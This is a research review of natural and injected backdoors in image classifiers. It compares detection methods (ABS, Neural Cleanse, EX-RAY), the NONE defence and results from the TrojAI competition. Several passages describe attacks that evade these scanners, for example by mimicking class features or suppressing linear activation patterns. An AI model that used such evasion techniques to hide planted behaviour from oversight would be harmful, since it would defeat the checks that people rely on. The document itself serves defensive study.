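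If the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was anywhere near 40%, they must still have learned something about the objects, since guessing would give 10%. Starvation was therefore less complete than in the experiment with digits above photographs. The tests used clean pictures, so they do not measure how often adding a corgi's number to a picture of another animal would make a network label it a corgi.

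Such a network would also fail the first condition for a backdoor, because it is not accurate on pictures without the mark. An artifact on every picture harms accuracy so much that anyone who tests the network on unmarked pictures would notice. A natural backdoor is more likely if the artifact is common enough for the network to learn but absent from many pictures, so that the network also has to learn the object. The tag on a fifth of the horses and the feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures are artifacts of this kind.

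### A trigger as a flat region

Wang and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for both injected and natural backdoors. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Suppose an image has only three pixels, and the trigger sets the third to 0.6. Stamping the trigger moves every image to the plane where the third value is 0.6. If the network assigns the target class to every point on that plane, the trigger always works.

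Their theorem generalises this example. It assumes a trigger with mask $m$ and pattern $t$ that is "complete", meaning that it works on every input, and "precise", meaning that no other trigger has the same effect. The inputs that activate the backdoor then form exactly one region,

$$\{x : Ax = b\}, \qquad A = \mathrm{diag}(m), \quad b = At$$

The matrix $A$ has the mask on its diagonal, so the equation only requires the pixels under the patch to have the trigger's values. Wang and colleagues call the region a hyperplane. Strictly, a hyperplane is defined by one linear condition, while a 3 by 3 pixel colour patch fixes 27 values, but the region is flat either way.

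The proof requires every mask value to be 0 or 1, which fits a sticker but not the half-transparent Chinese watermark. A real trigger also can't be perfectly precise, because a larger patch that contains the trigger works too. Wang and colleagues treat the theorem as an ideal that real backdoors approach. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies points in a plane, where the trigger sets the vertical position to 0.6. As they poisoned more of the training data, the region assigned to the target class came closer to a straight horizontal band.

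The theorem follows almost directly from the stamping formula, but it does not explain why training would produce such a region. Wang and colleagues suggest the reason is ReLU, whose graph consists of two straight pieces. If the inputs to a layer's ReLUs are all positive, the ReLUs pass them on unchanged and the layer behaves like a linear function, which makes flat regions easy to form. In a backdoored ResNet-18, only pictures with the trigger pushed the neurons responsible for the backdoor to the positive side, and no pictures did so in a clean network. However, the researchers built this backdoor with a method that confines it to chosen neurons, so it may be unusually easy to see.

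Backdoors can also form in networks without straight pieces. The researchers trained networks with three smoothly curved alternatives to ReLU, and the attacks still succeeded 99.8% to 100% of the time. They suspect that trained networks mostly use nearly straight parts of these curves.

This account is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that nonlinear steps increase the bias towards easy features. Their finding concerns which feature the network comes to prefer, while this account explains how linear behaviour helps a learned feature work on every picture. When the network behaves linearly, a fixed patch adds the same amount to the target class's score whatever else is in the picture.

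### Injected and natural triggers under NONE

Wang and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method called NONE, short for "non-linearity". After a round of ordinary training, it records how strongly each neuron responds to every training picture, and flags neurons whose values are almost always on the positive side. For each flagged neuron, it divides the values into a low group and a high group. It treats the low group as normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and discards a picture from the high group if its value $a$ is too far away:

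$$\left|\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}\right| \ge \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is a user-chosen cut-off. The method then resets the flagged neurons to new starting values and continues training on the remaining images.

For natural backdoors, the researchers used networks trained on clean data and triggers covering 2% to 12% of the picture. The table shows attack success rates for the CIFAR-10 and TrojAI datasets. TrojAI consists of artificial traffic signs on photographs of roads.

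| Trigger | Network and data | Ordinary training | With NONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Average over all networks in the main comparison | 93.34% | 1.91% |
| Natural | Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 87.62% | 34.21% |
| Natural | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.88% | 37.49% |
| Natural | VGG-11, TrojAI | 72.09% | 56.68% |
| Natural | ResNet-18, TrojAI | 54.33% | 34.98% |

With NONE, injected triggers almost stopped working, but natural triggers still changed about 41% of predictions on average, down from about 71%. (A later table in the paper gives 31.49% for VGG-16 with NONE, which would make little difference to the average.) NONE was still the most effective defence against natural triggers tested on the CIFAR-10 networks, as the other five barely changed the average.

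Wang and colleagues regard linearity as the root cause of both kinds of backdoor. If linearity were the whole explanation, a method that reduces it should work about equally well on both. Trigger size does not seem to account for the gap. An injected patch of 9 by 9 pixels covers about 8% of a CIFAR-10 picture, well within the size range of the natural triggers, and NONE reduced its success rate to 5.18%. NONE failed only with much larger patches, such as a 20 by 20 pixel patch that still worked 99.82% of the time.

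A more likely reason is that NONE also removes poisoned pictures. In tests on CIFAR-10, it found more than 99% of them, and nearly everything it discarded was poisoned. Training then continued on almost clean data, which would weaken an injected backdoor whether or not linearity had caused it. The researchers' own checks support this reading. When they used all the neurons in a layer to choose which pictures to discard, instead of only the most suspicious neurons, they chose less accurately, and the success rate after training of an attack with a different target for each class rose from about 1% to 72%.

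Clean data contain no poisoned images to discard. If a natural trigger comes from an artifact, the pictures with that artifact are genuine examples of their class, and the network can relearn the same shortcut from any that remain after the reset. Natural triggers may also be harder to measure. An injected trigger is known in advance, whereas a natural one is found by searching a trained model, and a new search after retraining may find a different trigger that works.

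An attacker who controls training can also avoid the linear behaviour that NONE looks for. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a loss term that kept the network's internal values similar for pictures with and without the trigger. The attack still succeeded between 68% and 95% of the time after NONE was applied, depending on the weight of that term.

Injected and natural patches may still have the same geometry, since any opaque patch that works on nearly every picture needs a nearly flat region of this kind, but that geometry is weak evidence of what created the region. NONE's partial success suggests that linear behaviour contributes to natural triggers, but they could also come from an artifact in the pictures, the network's design or the training procedure. Testing one natural trigger on several networks trained on the same data would help separate these possibilities.

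## What scanners find in models nobody poisoned

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained models on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 pictures to see how their scanner, also called ABS, would behave when no backdoor had been planted. The scanner found triggers for the class "deer" that looked like antlers, and these made the models classify most pictures of other classes as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the researchers think that some models relied on them so heavily that an antler could override whatever else was in the picture.

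Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) starts by testing single neurons. It runs the network on one clean picture per class and records how active each neuron is. Then it changes one neuron's activation in steps, keeps the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and records the outputs. A neuron is suspicious if some activation value raises the output for one class far more than for any other, on every picture. For example, a neuron that raises "aeroplane" by 9 and "ship" by 8 probably responds to something the two classes share, so it ranks below a neuron that raises "aeroplane" by 6 and no other class. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, ABS then runs a trigger inversion, which searches for a small patch that drives the neuron to the activation that raised the target class and disturbs the rest of the layer as little as possible. The model's score is the share of clean pictures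 that the best patch moves to the target class.

Almost all of the 177 models with planted backdoors scored 90% or more. Most clean models scored much lower, but their highest scores were 80% for two network designs on CIFAR-10 and 65% for one design on road signs. These percentages are rough because ABS had one picture per class, so 80% on CIFAR-10 means at most eight pictures out of ten.

Antlers are part of the deer, unlike an artifact such as a photographer's watermark, but how often they appear in a dataset depends partly on how the images were collected. In most deer species, only males grow antlers, and they shed them every year, so a dataset in which most deer have antlers reflects what people like to photograph.

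Class features like this also turn up in scans of poisoned models. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as a trigger for "aeroplane" in a CIFAR-10 network, then scanned the network with Neural Cleanse. Depending on the random starting point, the scan returned something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing 40%. So recovering a wing or antler doesn't prove that a model is clean.

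Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 models from a public collection, whose history they did not know. Half of the models estimated a person's age group and half estimated gender. The trigger for one age model moved 88% of 1,000 test pictures to "25 to 32", compared with 57% for the next most susceptible age model. They call the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but they could not have determined from a scan alone whether it had been poisoned or was only faulty.

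### Counting natural backdoors

The 56 models that Tao and colleagues downloaded were 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 language models and two models for program code. The ImageNet models came from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used software library, and the others came from public code repositories. Tao and colleagues assumed the models were all clean and describe no check of the training data. Their own detectors found the 315 natural backdoors. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and DualTanh, another inversion method, found 65.

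In the most striking example, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made VGG-16 assign the target class to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. This makes it far more powerful than ImageNet's Chinese watermark, which rarely changes a prediction to "carton". The planted patch used for comparison, from a published attack, covers about five times the area.

The detectors find more than other scanners partly because they look for more kinds of change. They can alter the whole picture as well as a patch, and they measure the size of the change in whatever way suits it, such as the number of altered pixels or the distance between two lists of internal features. The search then adds a penalty for size:

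$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = k\left[\frac{\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\, h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right]^b$$

Here $g(x)$ is the altered picture, $h$ converts a picture into the chosen form, $\Phi$ is the distance, $\beta$ is the largest change allowed, and $k$ and $b$ are constants, with $b > 1$. If $b$ were 10, the penalty would be about a thousandth of $k$ for a change half the limit and about a thousand times $k$ for a change twice the limit. The penalty therefore does little to push the search toward triggers much smaller than the limit.

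The table shows some of the results for the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each figure is an average of the detectors' best success rates on each network.

| Kind of trigger | What it does to the picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a small fixed area | 88.3% |
| Composite | Replaces half of the picture | 99.95% |
| Blend | Lays a faint pattern over the whole picture | 86.4% |
| Filter | Changes the colours like a photo filter | 68.0% |
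| Warping | Bends the picture slightly | 31.5% |

Tao and colleagues calculated these rates on the whole test set, including pictures that already belonged to the target class, so the rates are somewhat too high. Because the rate for warping was low, they concluded that warping backdoors do not occur naturally, although attackers can plant them.

The composite triggers are the weakest part of the count. The third condition of Tao and colleagues' definition is that a person's reading of the image stays the same, and a person shown a picture that is half cat and half aeroplane no longer sees just a cat. They admit that the high success rate is unsurprising, but they still treat these triggers as backdoors. In practice, they accepted a natural trigger if it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger in the literature. One published attack combines halves of two pictures, so half a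 picture was within the limit. Under this rule, the number of backdoors in an unchanged model can rise when someone publishes an attack with a larger trigger.

The comparison with the older scanners is also uneven, since those scanners found only patches. On the other hand, the count of 315 could be too low. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target classes per model for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of classes for label-specific ones. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and almost a million ordered pairs, so a longer search would probably find more.

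The total thus depends on the search as much as on the models. The patch results are more solid. The search found a patch with a success rate above 75% for each of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and a patch of limited size leaves most of the original picture visible.

### Evidence that the data are the cause

If natural triggers come from the dataset, a trigger built on some networks should also work on others trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues tested this with eight CIFAR-10 networks of different designs. They built four triggers with "cat" as the target, each using 100 pictures and three of the networks together, and tested them on the other five. The triggers were a pixel trigger and a feature trigger that changed the whole picture, each in a universal version and a version for dogs only. Most had success rates above 70% on the new networks. The universal feature trigger did worse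 on three of them but still worked on about half of the pictures.

The researchers suspect that the networks learn similar low-level spurious features from the data. The experiment shows that the triggers are more than quirks of one trained network, but not that they are artifacts, because a pattern that resembled a real cat's ear or eye would also carry over to other networks. All eight networks were also convolutional. A more direct test would train the same network design on different data, such as cat pictures from another source.

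Other experiments suggest that the network's design is a contributing cause. Triggers built on two networks from one family, such as VGG or ResNet, usually worked better on other networks in that family than on networks from other families. Tao and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 several times, changing one training setting each time. Smaller batches (fewer pictures per training step) lowered the existing triggers' success rates by around 20 percentage points, but the rates stayed near or above 50%. Most other settings made less difference.

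### Defences made for planted triggers

Methods that stop planted triggers mostly failed against natural ones. STRIP, for example, blends each picture a model receives in use with many clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary. A planted trigger tends to force the same answer whatever is blended in, so STRIP flags pictures with low variation. Tao and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly rejected 1% of clean pictures. At that setting, it missed less than 20% of pictures with universal pixel triggers on only 3 of the 20 ImageNet networks, and less than 20% of those with label-specific triggers on only one network. Their explanation is that a natural trigger consists of the same kinds of features as ordinary pictures, so blending obscures it.

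Fine-pruning failed for a similar reason. It removes neurons that clean images barely activate, which planted backdoors often use, and then trains the network a little more on clean data. The pixel triggers worked just as well afterward, apparently because they depend on neurons that the network also needs to classify clean images.

Model hardening was more successful. This method searches for triggers during further training and teaches the network to resist each one it finds. Anders and colleagues did something similar with known watermarks, but hardening doesn't require the developer to know the artifact in advance. The table shows the success rates for one CIFAR-10 network, each from a new search after hardening.

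| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Patch | Composite | Sunrise style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07% | 94.99% | 100% | 89.87% |
| Hardened with patches | 91.04% | 26.93% | 100% | 73.28% |
| Hardened with feature changes | 92.02% | 82.12% | 100% | 35.83% |

Hardening a model against one kind of trigger gave only limited protection against the other. The composite triggers still worked every time. This is another reason not to count them as backdoors, because a network's output should change when the input includes half a picture of something else.

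These differences may not reliably show whether a trigger is natural or planted. An attacker could try to make a planted trigger behave more like ordinary features, so that it survives fine-pruning and looks natural. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored networks to make their internal activations as similar as possible for pictures with and without the trigger. The trigger still worked every time, and accuracy fell by about three points or less. ABS detected these networks once it examined 40 candidate neurons instead of ten, but neither study tested whether such a backdoor would pass as natural under STRIP or fine-pruning.

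### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

IARPA's programme on backdoors, TrojAI, began in 2020 and tested scanners in a public competition. The organisers trained many models, planted backdoors in some, and asked the research teams to identify those models. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme concentrated on finished models and did not cover methods for finding poisoned examples in a dataset.

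The clean models made the second round hard. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Most teams could not exceed an AUROC of 0.80 in distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

The number of false alarms depended on how large a trigger the scanner was allowed to use, not only on the models. The planted polygons in this round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, roughly the areas of squares with sides of 9 and 57 pixels. A scanner with a low limit would miss the large ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit for ABS from 400 to 3,200 pixels, the false alarms rose to more than 400 of the 552 clean models. That is over 72%, compared with the 40% they give elsewhere.

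ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported clean model number 123 as backdoored. Two of its classes were artificial traffic signs, blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a small trigger that made the model classify pictures of one sign as the other, and the trigger looked like the second sign's symbol. That symbol defines the second sign's class, so a person who saw it there might also change their answer. In that case the model has learned the task correctly, and the trigger does not meet the behavioural definition of a backdoor.

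Dataset artifacts probably do not explain most of these alarms. The organisers pasted each sign onto a randomly chosen photograph of a road, so the background should not help predict the class. The pictures also did not come from websites or hospitals that add their own marks to images. Similarities between signs and peculiarities of the networks are more plausible causes.

Liu and colleagues consider natural backdoors between similar classes inevitable and not the fault of the model's developers, and they want scanners to filter these alarms out. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit both. Reese and colleagues lean towards this second view, reporting that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix safety flaws in models that nobody attacked. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the scan. Someone looking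 for sabotage will regard the antlers as a false alarm, but someone who relies on the model's answers might want to know about them.

### Artifacts, class features and unreadable patterns

A natural trigger can be a dataset artifact, a genuine feature of the target class, or a pattern with no recognizable content. The examples below are those that researchers describe in enough detail to sort into these types.

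| Trigger | Model | What it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Antlers, for "deer" | Clean CIFAR-10 models | Class feature |
| Central symbol, for another traffic sign | TrojAI model 123 | Class feature that defines the sign |
| Eye and beak, for "junco" | Clean ImageNet model | Class feature |
| Ripples like raindrops or water waves | 20 downloaded image classifiers | No visible meaning |

The third example is a 25-by-25-pixel patch for the junco, a small bird. When the patch was placed in the top left corner of hummingbird pictures, the model labelled 78% of them as juncos. Unlike the symbol on the traffic sign, the patch would hardly mislead a person, who would see a hummingbird with a smudge in the corner. A genuine class feature can therefore be a backdoor in the behavioural sense if the model gives it too much weight in the wrong place.

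Tao and colleagues found the ripples with a search that altered the picture's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns of light and dark that make it up. On average, the ripples moved 89.4% of the pictures to the target class, mostly by changing the finest patterns. The ripples depict nothing, but they could still have a cause in the data. Cameras and file compression also affect fine patterns, and a network might learn such traces if they differed between classes, though no one has shown that this happened here.

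None of the triggers in the table is a confirmed dataset artifact. Liu and colleagues suggest that a natural backdoor between two classes that look different to people may mean some feature is too common in one class's training pictures. Someone would still have to find the feature in those pictures and confirm its effect with an insertion test.

The search by Neuhaus and colleagues came closer when it found the hummingbirds' feeder, but it used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, and such networks give recognisable pictures. A scanner run on an ordinary network might respond to a real artifact but return a pattern nobody recognises.

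### Why a scanner may miss a watermark

No published study seems to have scanned a model trained on data with a documented accidental watermark and recovered that watermark as a trigger. The copyright tag on the horse pictures and the Chinese characters on the carton images would both suit such a test.

Tao and colleagues' ImageNet scan included GoogLeNet, in which Bykov and colleagues found 285 outputs that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. But the scan tried at most six random targets per model out of 1,000 classes, so the chance that it tried "carton" as a universal target on any one model was at most 0.6%.

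ABS flagged a face-recognition model with a planted watermark. The trigger it recovered worked on all the test images, compared with 10% for a clean model. But the attackers had retrained the flagged model to respond strongly to the watermark. A high score also means only that ABS found some trigger that works, which may not be the watermark.

An accidental watermark is at a disadvantage in the search because of its size. Suppose that the strokes of the Chinese watermark that Li and colleagues added to ImageNet's validation pictures fill 40% of the space around each character. The watermark has six characters in squares of 36 by 36 pixels, so it alters about

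$$6 \times 36 \times 36 \times 0.4 \approx 3{,}110$$

pixels. Neural Cleanse measures a trigger by the sum of its mask values, which are about 0.5 on the strokes, and this gives a size of about 1,555. An opaque tag in a corner, 60 pixels wide and 10 high with letters that also fill 40% of the space, would have a size of only 240.

| Mark | Pixels altered | Sum of mask values |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque corner tag | 240 | 240 |
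| Tao and colleagues' natural patch, if opaque | 484 | 484 |
| Chinese watermark at half strength | 3,110 | 1,555 |

If the tag and the watermark worked equally well, the search would return the tag, which is less than a sixth of the size. A scanner that counts altered pixels doesn't account for the watermark's translucency, which gives the tag a thirteenfold advantage. Either kind of scanner would also favour a patch like Tao and colleagues', if one exists for the same target class. The search might also return only part of the watermark, such as a few strokes, which a person would have trouble recognising as text.

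Size limits can exclude the watermark. Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network with planted triggers of different sizes. It detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. By the estimate above, the Chinese watermark alters about 6% of an ImageNet picture, and it is larger than the planted patch of about 2,300 pixels that Tao and colleagues used for comparison. Their search for faint overlays would suit the watermark better, but the published attack that search is based on replaces at most 20% of each pixel's value, while the watermark replaces about half.

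Even without these limits, the watermark would be too weak, because its success rate is far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires of a trigger. The search would have to strengthen or replace it. A scan designed for watermarks could fix the overlay's shape and transparency, try every class as a target, and report small increases in a class's probability as well as changed predictions. It could use other text of the same size as a control.

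## Comparing a trigger's features with the class's own features

Scanners in the TrojAI competition raised false alarms because small triggers also exist naturally between similar classes, such as the two blue octagons. Size is therefore a poor way to tell an injected trigger from a natural one. Liu and colleagues built an add-on called EX-RAY to filter out these false alarms by examining the trigger's features. EX-RAY classifies a trigger as natural if the trigger turns one sign into another by supplying the features that already distinguish the two signs, and as injected if it works through other features.

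The comparison uses features inside the network rather than pixels, because the same symbol can appear in different positions and a recovered trigger often looks like noise. Comparing the internal activations directly doesn't work well either. The distance between victim pictures with the trigger and the target class was 0.74 for the natural trigger in the octagon model and 0.59 for the planted trigger in a backdoored model, although a natural trigger should bring the pictures closer. When Liu and colleagues compared only the 10% most important neurons, the distances were almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.22. A feature can be important for recognising a sign without helping to distinguish it from a very similar sign, so EX-RAY searches for features that distinguish the two.

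### Exchanging features between two pictures

A convolutional network's layer produces a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned feature responds across the picture. EX-RAY splits the network at one layer, usually the second-to-last convolutional one. The part up to that layer, $g$, turns a picture into feature maps, and the rest, $h$, turns the feature maps into a class. Take a picture $x_v$ of the victim class $V$ and a picture $x_t$ of the target class $T$. EX-RAY looks for a mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, where 0 leaves the map alone, 1 exchanges it between the two pictures, and values in between mix the two versions. The mask has to satisfy two conditions:

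$$h\big(M \odot g(x_v) + (1-M) \odot g(x_t)\big) = V$$

$$h\big((1-M) \odot g(x_v) + M \odot g(x_t)\big) = T$$

EX-RAY looks for the mask with the smallest sum that meets two conditions. The network must classify the target picture as the victim class when that picture is given the victim's masked features, and it must classify the victim picture as the target class when that picture is given the target's masked features.

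Suppose there are five feature maps, each a single number, and $h$ outputs $T$ if the sum of maps 1, 3 and 5 is above 8.

| Picture | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Total of maps 1, 3 and 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | V |
| Target | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 13 | T |
| Victim with trigger A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | T |
| Victim with trigger B | 9 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 13 | T |

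Exchanging map 3 between the victim and the target changes their totals to 10 and 7, which flips both answers. A partial exchange is enough. The two differ by 6 in map 3. The victim has to gain more than 4, or two thirds of that difference, and the target has to lose 5, or five sixths. The same mask has to flip both answers, so the smallest mask that works is about 0.83 on map 3 and 0 elsewhere.

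A real network has too many feature maps to solve this by hand. EX-RAY starts with a mask of all ones, which exchanges everything and so should satisfy both conditions, and then shrinks it by minimising

$$\mathrm{sum}(M) + w_1\,\mathrm{CE}_1 + w_2\,\mathrm{CE}_2$$

The two CE terms are classification losses that grow when their conditions fail. Each term's weight ($w_1$ or $w_2$) is large while its loss is above a threshold and small once it is below, so the search restores a failed condition before it goes back to shrinking the mask. To compare whole classes, EX-RAY searches for a single mask that works for many pairs of pictures. Ten pictures of each class give 100 possible pairs, so it shuffles both sets and uses only ten pairs, with each picture appearing once.

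The conditions run in both directions because a trigger can work by hiding the victim's features instead of adding the target's. Liu and colleagues tested this on one clean model from the competition's third round. When they required only that victims become targets, the masks for the trigger and for the two classes shared one entry. When they also required the reverse, the masks had much in common.

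### From two masks to a verdict

EX-RAY computes a mask $M_1$ for victim pictures against target pictures, and a mask $M_2$ for victim pictures against the same pictures with the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

$$\mathrm{sum}\big(\min(M_1, M_2)\big) > \beta \cdot \min\big(\mathrm{sum}(M_1),\, \mathrm{sum}(M_2)\big)$$

The left side adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature map, which gives the size of the overlap. The cut-off $\beta$ is 0.8 by default, so the overlap must exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

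In the example, trigger A raises map 3, as a real target picture would. Its mask is about 0.67 on map 3, and its overlap with $M_1$ is also 0.67, the full size of the smaller mask, so the trigger counts as natural. Trigger B works through map 1, which is inactive in both classes. Its mask is about 0.56 on map 1 and has no overlap with $M_1$, so the trigger counts as injected.

Searching for a mask with only a few pictures can give different results, so two masks may differ even though either would work. EX-RAY therefore adds a cross-check that uses $M_2$ to exchange features between victim and target pictures, and $M_1$ to exchange them between victim pictures with and without the trigger. If each of the four exchanges gives the intended class for more than 80% of the pictures, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural even if the masks overlap too little.

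A model counts as clean only if all its triggers are natural, so a single natural trigger that EX-RAY fails to recognise is enough for a false alarm. On the competition models, the scanner ABS produced an average of 8.5 triggers per model, which gave EX-RAY several chances to make this error.

### False alarms removed and backdoors lost

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with generous limits on trigger size, so that it would miss few backdoors, and then applied EX-RAY to the triggers it found. The table shows how many models ABS flagged alone and with EX-RAY. "Polygon" triggers are coloured shapes, and "filter" triggers change the colours of the whole image.

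| Models | False alarms | Backdoors found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 0.710 → 0.883 |
| Round 2, filter | 293 → 32 of 552 | 260 → 204 of 276 | 0.626 → 0.874 |
| Round 3, polygon | 208 → 46 of 504 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 0.702 → 0.870 |
| Round 3, filter | 334 → 39 of 504 | 213 → 149 of 252 | 0.528 → 0.812 |
| Round 4, polygon | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 0.442 → 0.859 |
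| Round 4, filter | 376 → 46 of 504 | 331 → 242 of 361 | 0.531 → 0.809 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 0 of 17 | 7 → 7 of 7 | 0.708 → 1.000 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms but lost up to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. The gain in accuracy looks larger than it is because ABS alone was often less accurate than labeling every model clean, which would score 0.667 in round 2 and 0.779 on the polygon models of round 4.

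Missed backdoors matter more to someone looking for sabotage than the accuracy suggests. In the first row of the table, 78 of the 276 backdoored models pass as clean, compared with 22 for ABS alone. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are. A third of the models in that row had one. If only one in a hundred did and the error rates stayed the same, a scan of 10,000 models would flag about 72 backdoored models and 341 clean ones, so about one alarm in six would be correct. With ABS alone, about one in 43 would be correct.

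The result also depends on the layer that EX-RAY examines. On the same round 2 polygon models, EX-RAY found 141 backdoors with 6 false alarms when it examined the last convolutional layer, and 215 backdoors with 54 false alarms when it examined a middle layer. Leaving out the cross-check raised the false alarms from 19 to 33 and the detections from 198 to 206. The cut-off $\beta$ mattered less: accuracy stayed between 0.829 and 0.890 for values from 0.7 to 0.95.

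Liu and colleagues compared EX-RAY with simpler ways to filter the same triggers. Several used attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, and then compared only the most important neurons. On the round 2 polygon models, the most accurate of them had an accuracy of 0.847, against EX-RAY's 0.883. One called DeepLift left fewer false alarms than EX-RAY (11 instead of 19) but kept only 152 of the backdoors. The gap was smaller on the round 2 filter models, where DeepLift reached 0.869 and EX-RAY 0.874. On the 24 ImageNet models, neither EX-RAY nor a plain comparison of activations made any mistakes.

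The hidden test sets provide more independent evidence, because IARPA ran the scanners on its own server and the teams did not know which models had backdoors. On these sets, EX-RAY raised the AUROC of ABS from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. EX-RAY also reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms on the round 2 models from 332 to 73, but correct detections fell from 180 to 127.

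A method that recognises differences between similar classes suits the competition's traffic signs, but the results provide little evidence about models whose natural triggers come from watermarks or backgrounds.

### Large triggers in the conference version

The later version of the paper, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), instead presents the method as a way to find backdoors with triggers too large for ordinary scanners. Because detection no longer depends on trigger size, the scanner can accept triggers that cover up to half of the image, and EX-RAY filters out the many natural triggers that result.

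The composite attack uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger. For example, a butterfly beside a cat makes the model classify the image as "bird". In tests of this attack on five datasets, EX-RAY classified 83% to 88% of the models correctly, compared with 58% to 70% for ABS alone. Another attack uses the faint reflection of a second picture as its trigger, as if the photo had been taken through a window. EX-RAY classified 80% to 85% of these models correctly, compared with 55% to 68% for ABS alone.

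The hidden-trigger attack is the closest of the tested attacks to an accidental artifact, because it uses clean-label poisoning. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled pictures of the target class so that the model's internal activations for them resemble those for victim pictures with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training set. EX-RAY found 15 of 17 such backdoors in ImageNet models and raised 3 false alarms on 17 clean models. It can therefore detect some backdoors planted without changing a label, though visible marks pasted onto target pictures would be a different problem.

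In this version, Liu and colleagues describe a backdoor as essentially misclassification caused by features that do not belong to the target class. That description fits the butterfly and would exclude the antlers that a scan of a clean model again returned for "deer". But it doesn't mention an attacker, so it would also cover a watermark that came with the dataset, since the watermark isn't a feature of the object either.

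### Repairing injected and natural backdoors

In the 2021 version, Liu and colleagues also tested whether one kind of backdoor is easier for a developer to remove than the other. They took five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 networks, stamped the recovered triggers on victim pictures, kept the correct labels, and continued training the networks on these pictures. They then searched for new triggers. A larger trigger after this repair means the weakness has become harder to exploit.

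| Trigger | Average size before | Average size after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 19 | 97 | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| Natural | 25.8 | 60.2 | 88.7% | 85.9% |

Repair made the injected triggers grow about fivefold. The natural ones grew a little more than twofold, with a greater loss of accuracy. In one clean network, the natural trigger that made the network classify cats as dogs grew from 24 to 59 but was still among the smallest triggers after repair. The network can unlearn a planted patch because the patch has no connection with the class, but no amount of further training makes cats and dogs less similar.

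Liu and colleagues offer this as a first insight, not as a test of whether a trigger was planted, and ten networks would be too few for such a test. An accidental watermark might also behave like the planted patch. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 with random watermarks, the network regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the carton watermark, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. How easily a network can be repaired may therefore depend on whether the trigger is part of the object rather than on whether someone planted it.

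### Two failures and three attempts at evasion

Liu and colleagues give an example model for each kind of error. In a clean model, the victim and target signs looked almost the same, including their central symbols. Almost any small disturbance could change the network's prediction from one to the other, and the trigger that ABS found did not resemble the features that distinguish them, so EX-RAY mistook it for an injected trigger. Natural triggers without a recognisable meaning, such as the ripples that Tao and colleagues found, might cause the same error, though that depends on the network's internal features rather than on how the pattern looks to a person.

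EX-RAY wrongly classified one backdoored model as clean because the planted trigger's features overlapped with the features that distinguish two of the signs. The trigger was a red polygon, and the main difference between the signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one.

Nobody had chosen the red polygon to deceive EX-RAY, but an attacker could choose a trigger for that purpose. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues cut pieces from a dog picture and planted them as triggers for "dog" in CIFAR-10 networks, with ten networks for each trigger size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels.

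| Size of the piece in pixels | Success rate on clean networks | Backdoored networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 100% |
| 120 | 56% | 100% |
| 160 | 63% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues reply that the largest piece is hardly a meaningful attack, since it covers a fifth of the picture and already makes networks that nobody attacked classify 70% of pictures as dogs. This is a fair point about the danger, because an attacker gains little from planting something that works anyway. But it doesn't help determine a backdoor's origin. Somebody had tampered with the training data of all ten networks, and EX-RAY classified half of them as clean.

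Another attack trained the network so that pictures with a planted patch produced internal activations like those of real pictures of the target class. Liu and colleagues varied the attack's strength with a weight. At a weight of 100, EX-RAY detected the backdoored network and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. At 1,000, it wrongly flagged 65%, but the attacked network's accuracy had dropped from 89% to 82%, which a customer might notice. The clean networks were the same throughout, so the rise in false alarms presumably comes from loosening the cut-off enough to still catch the attack.

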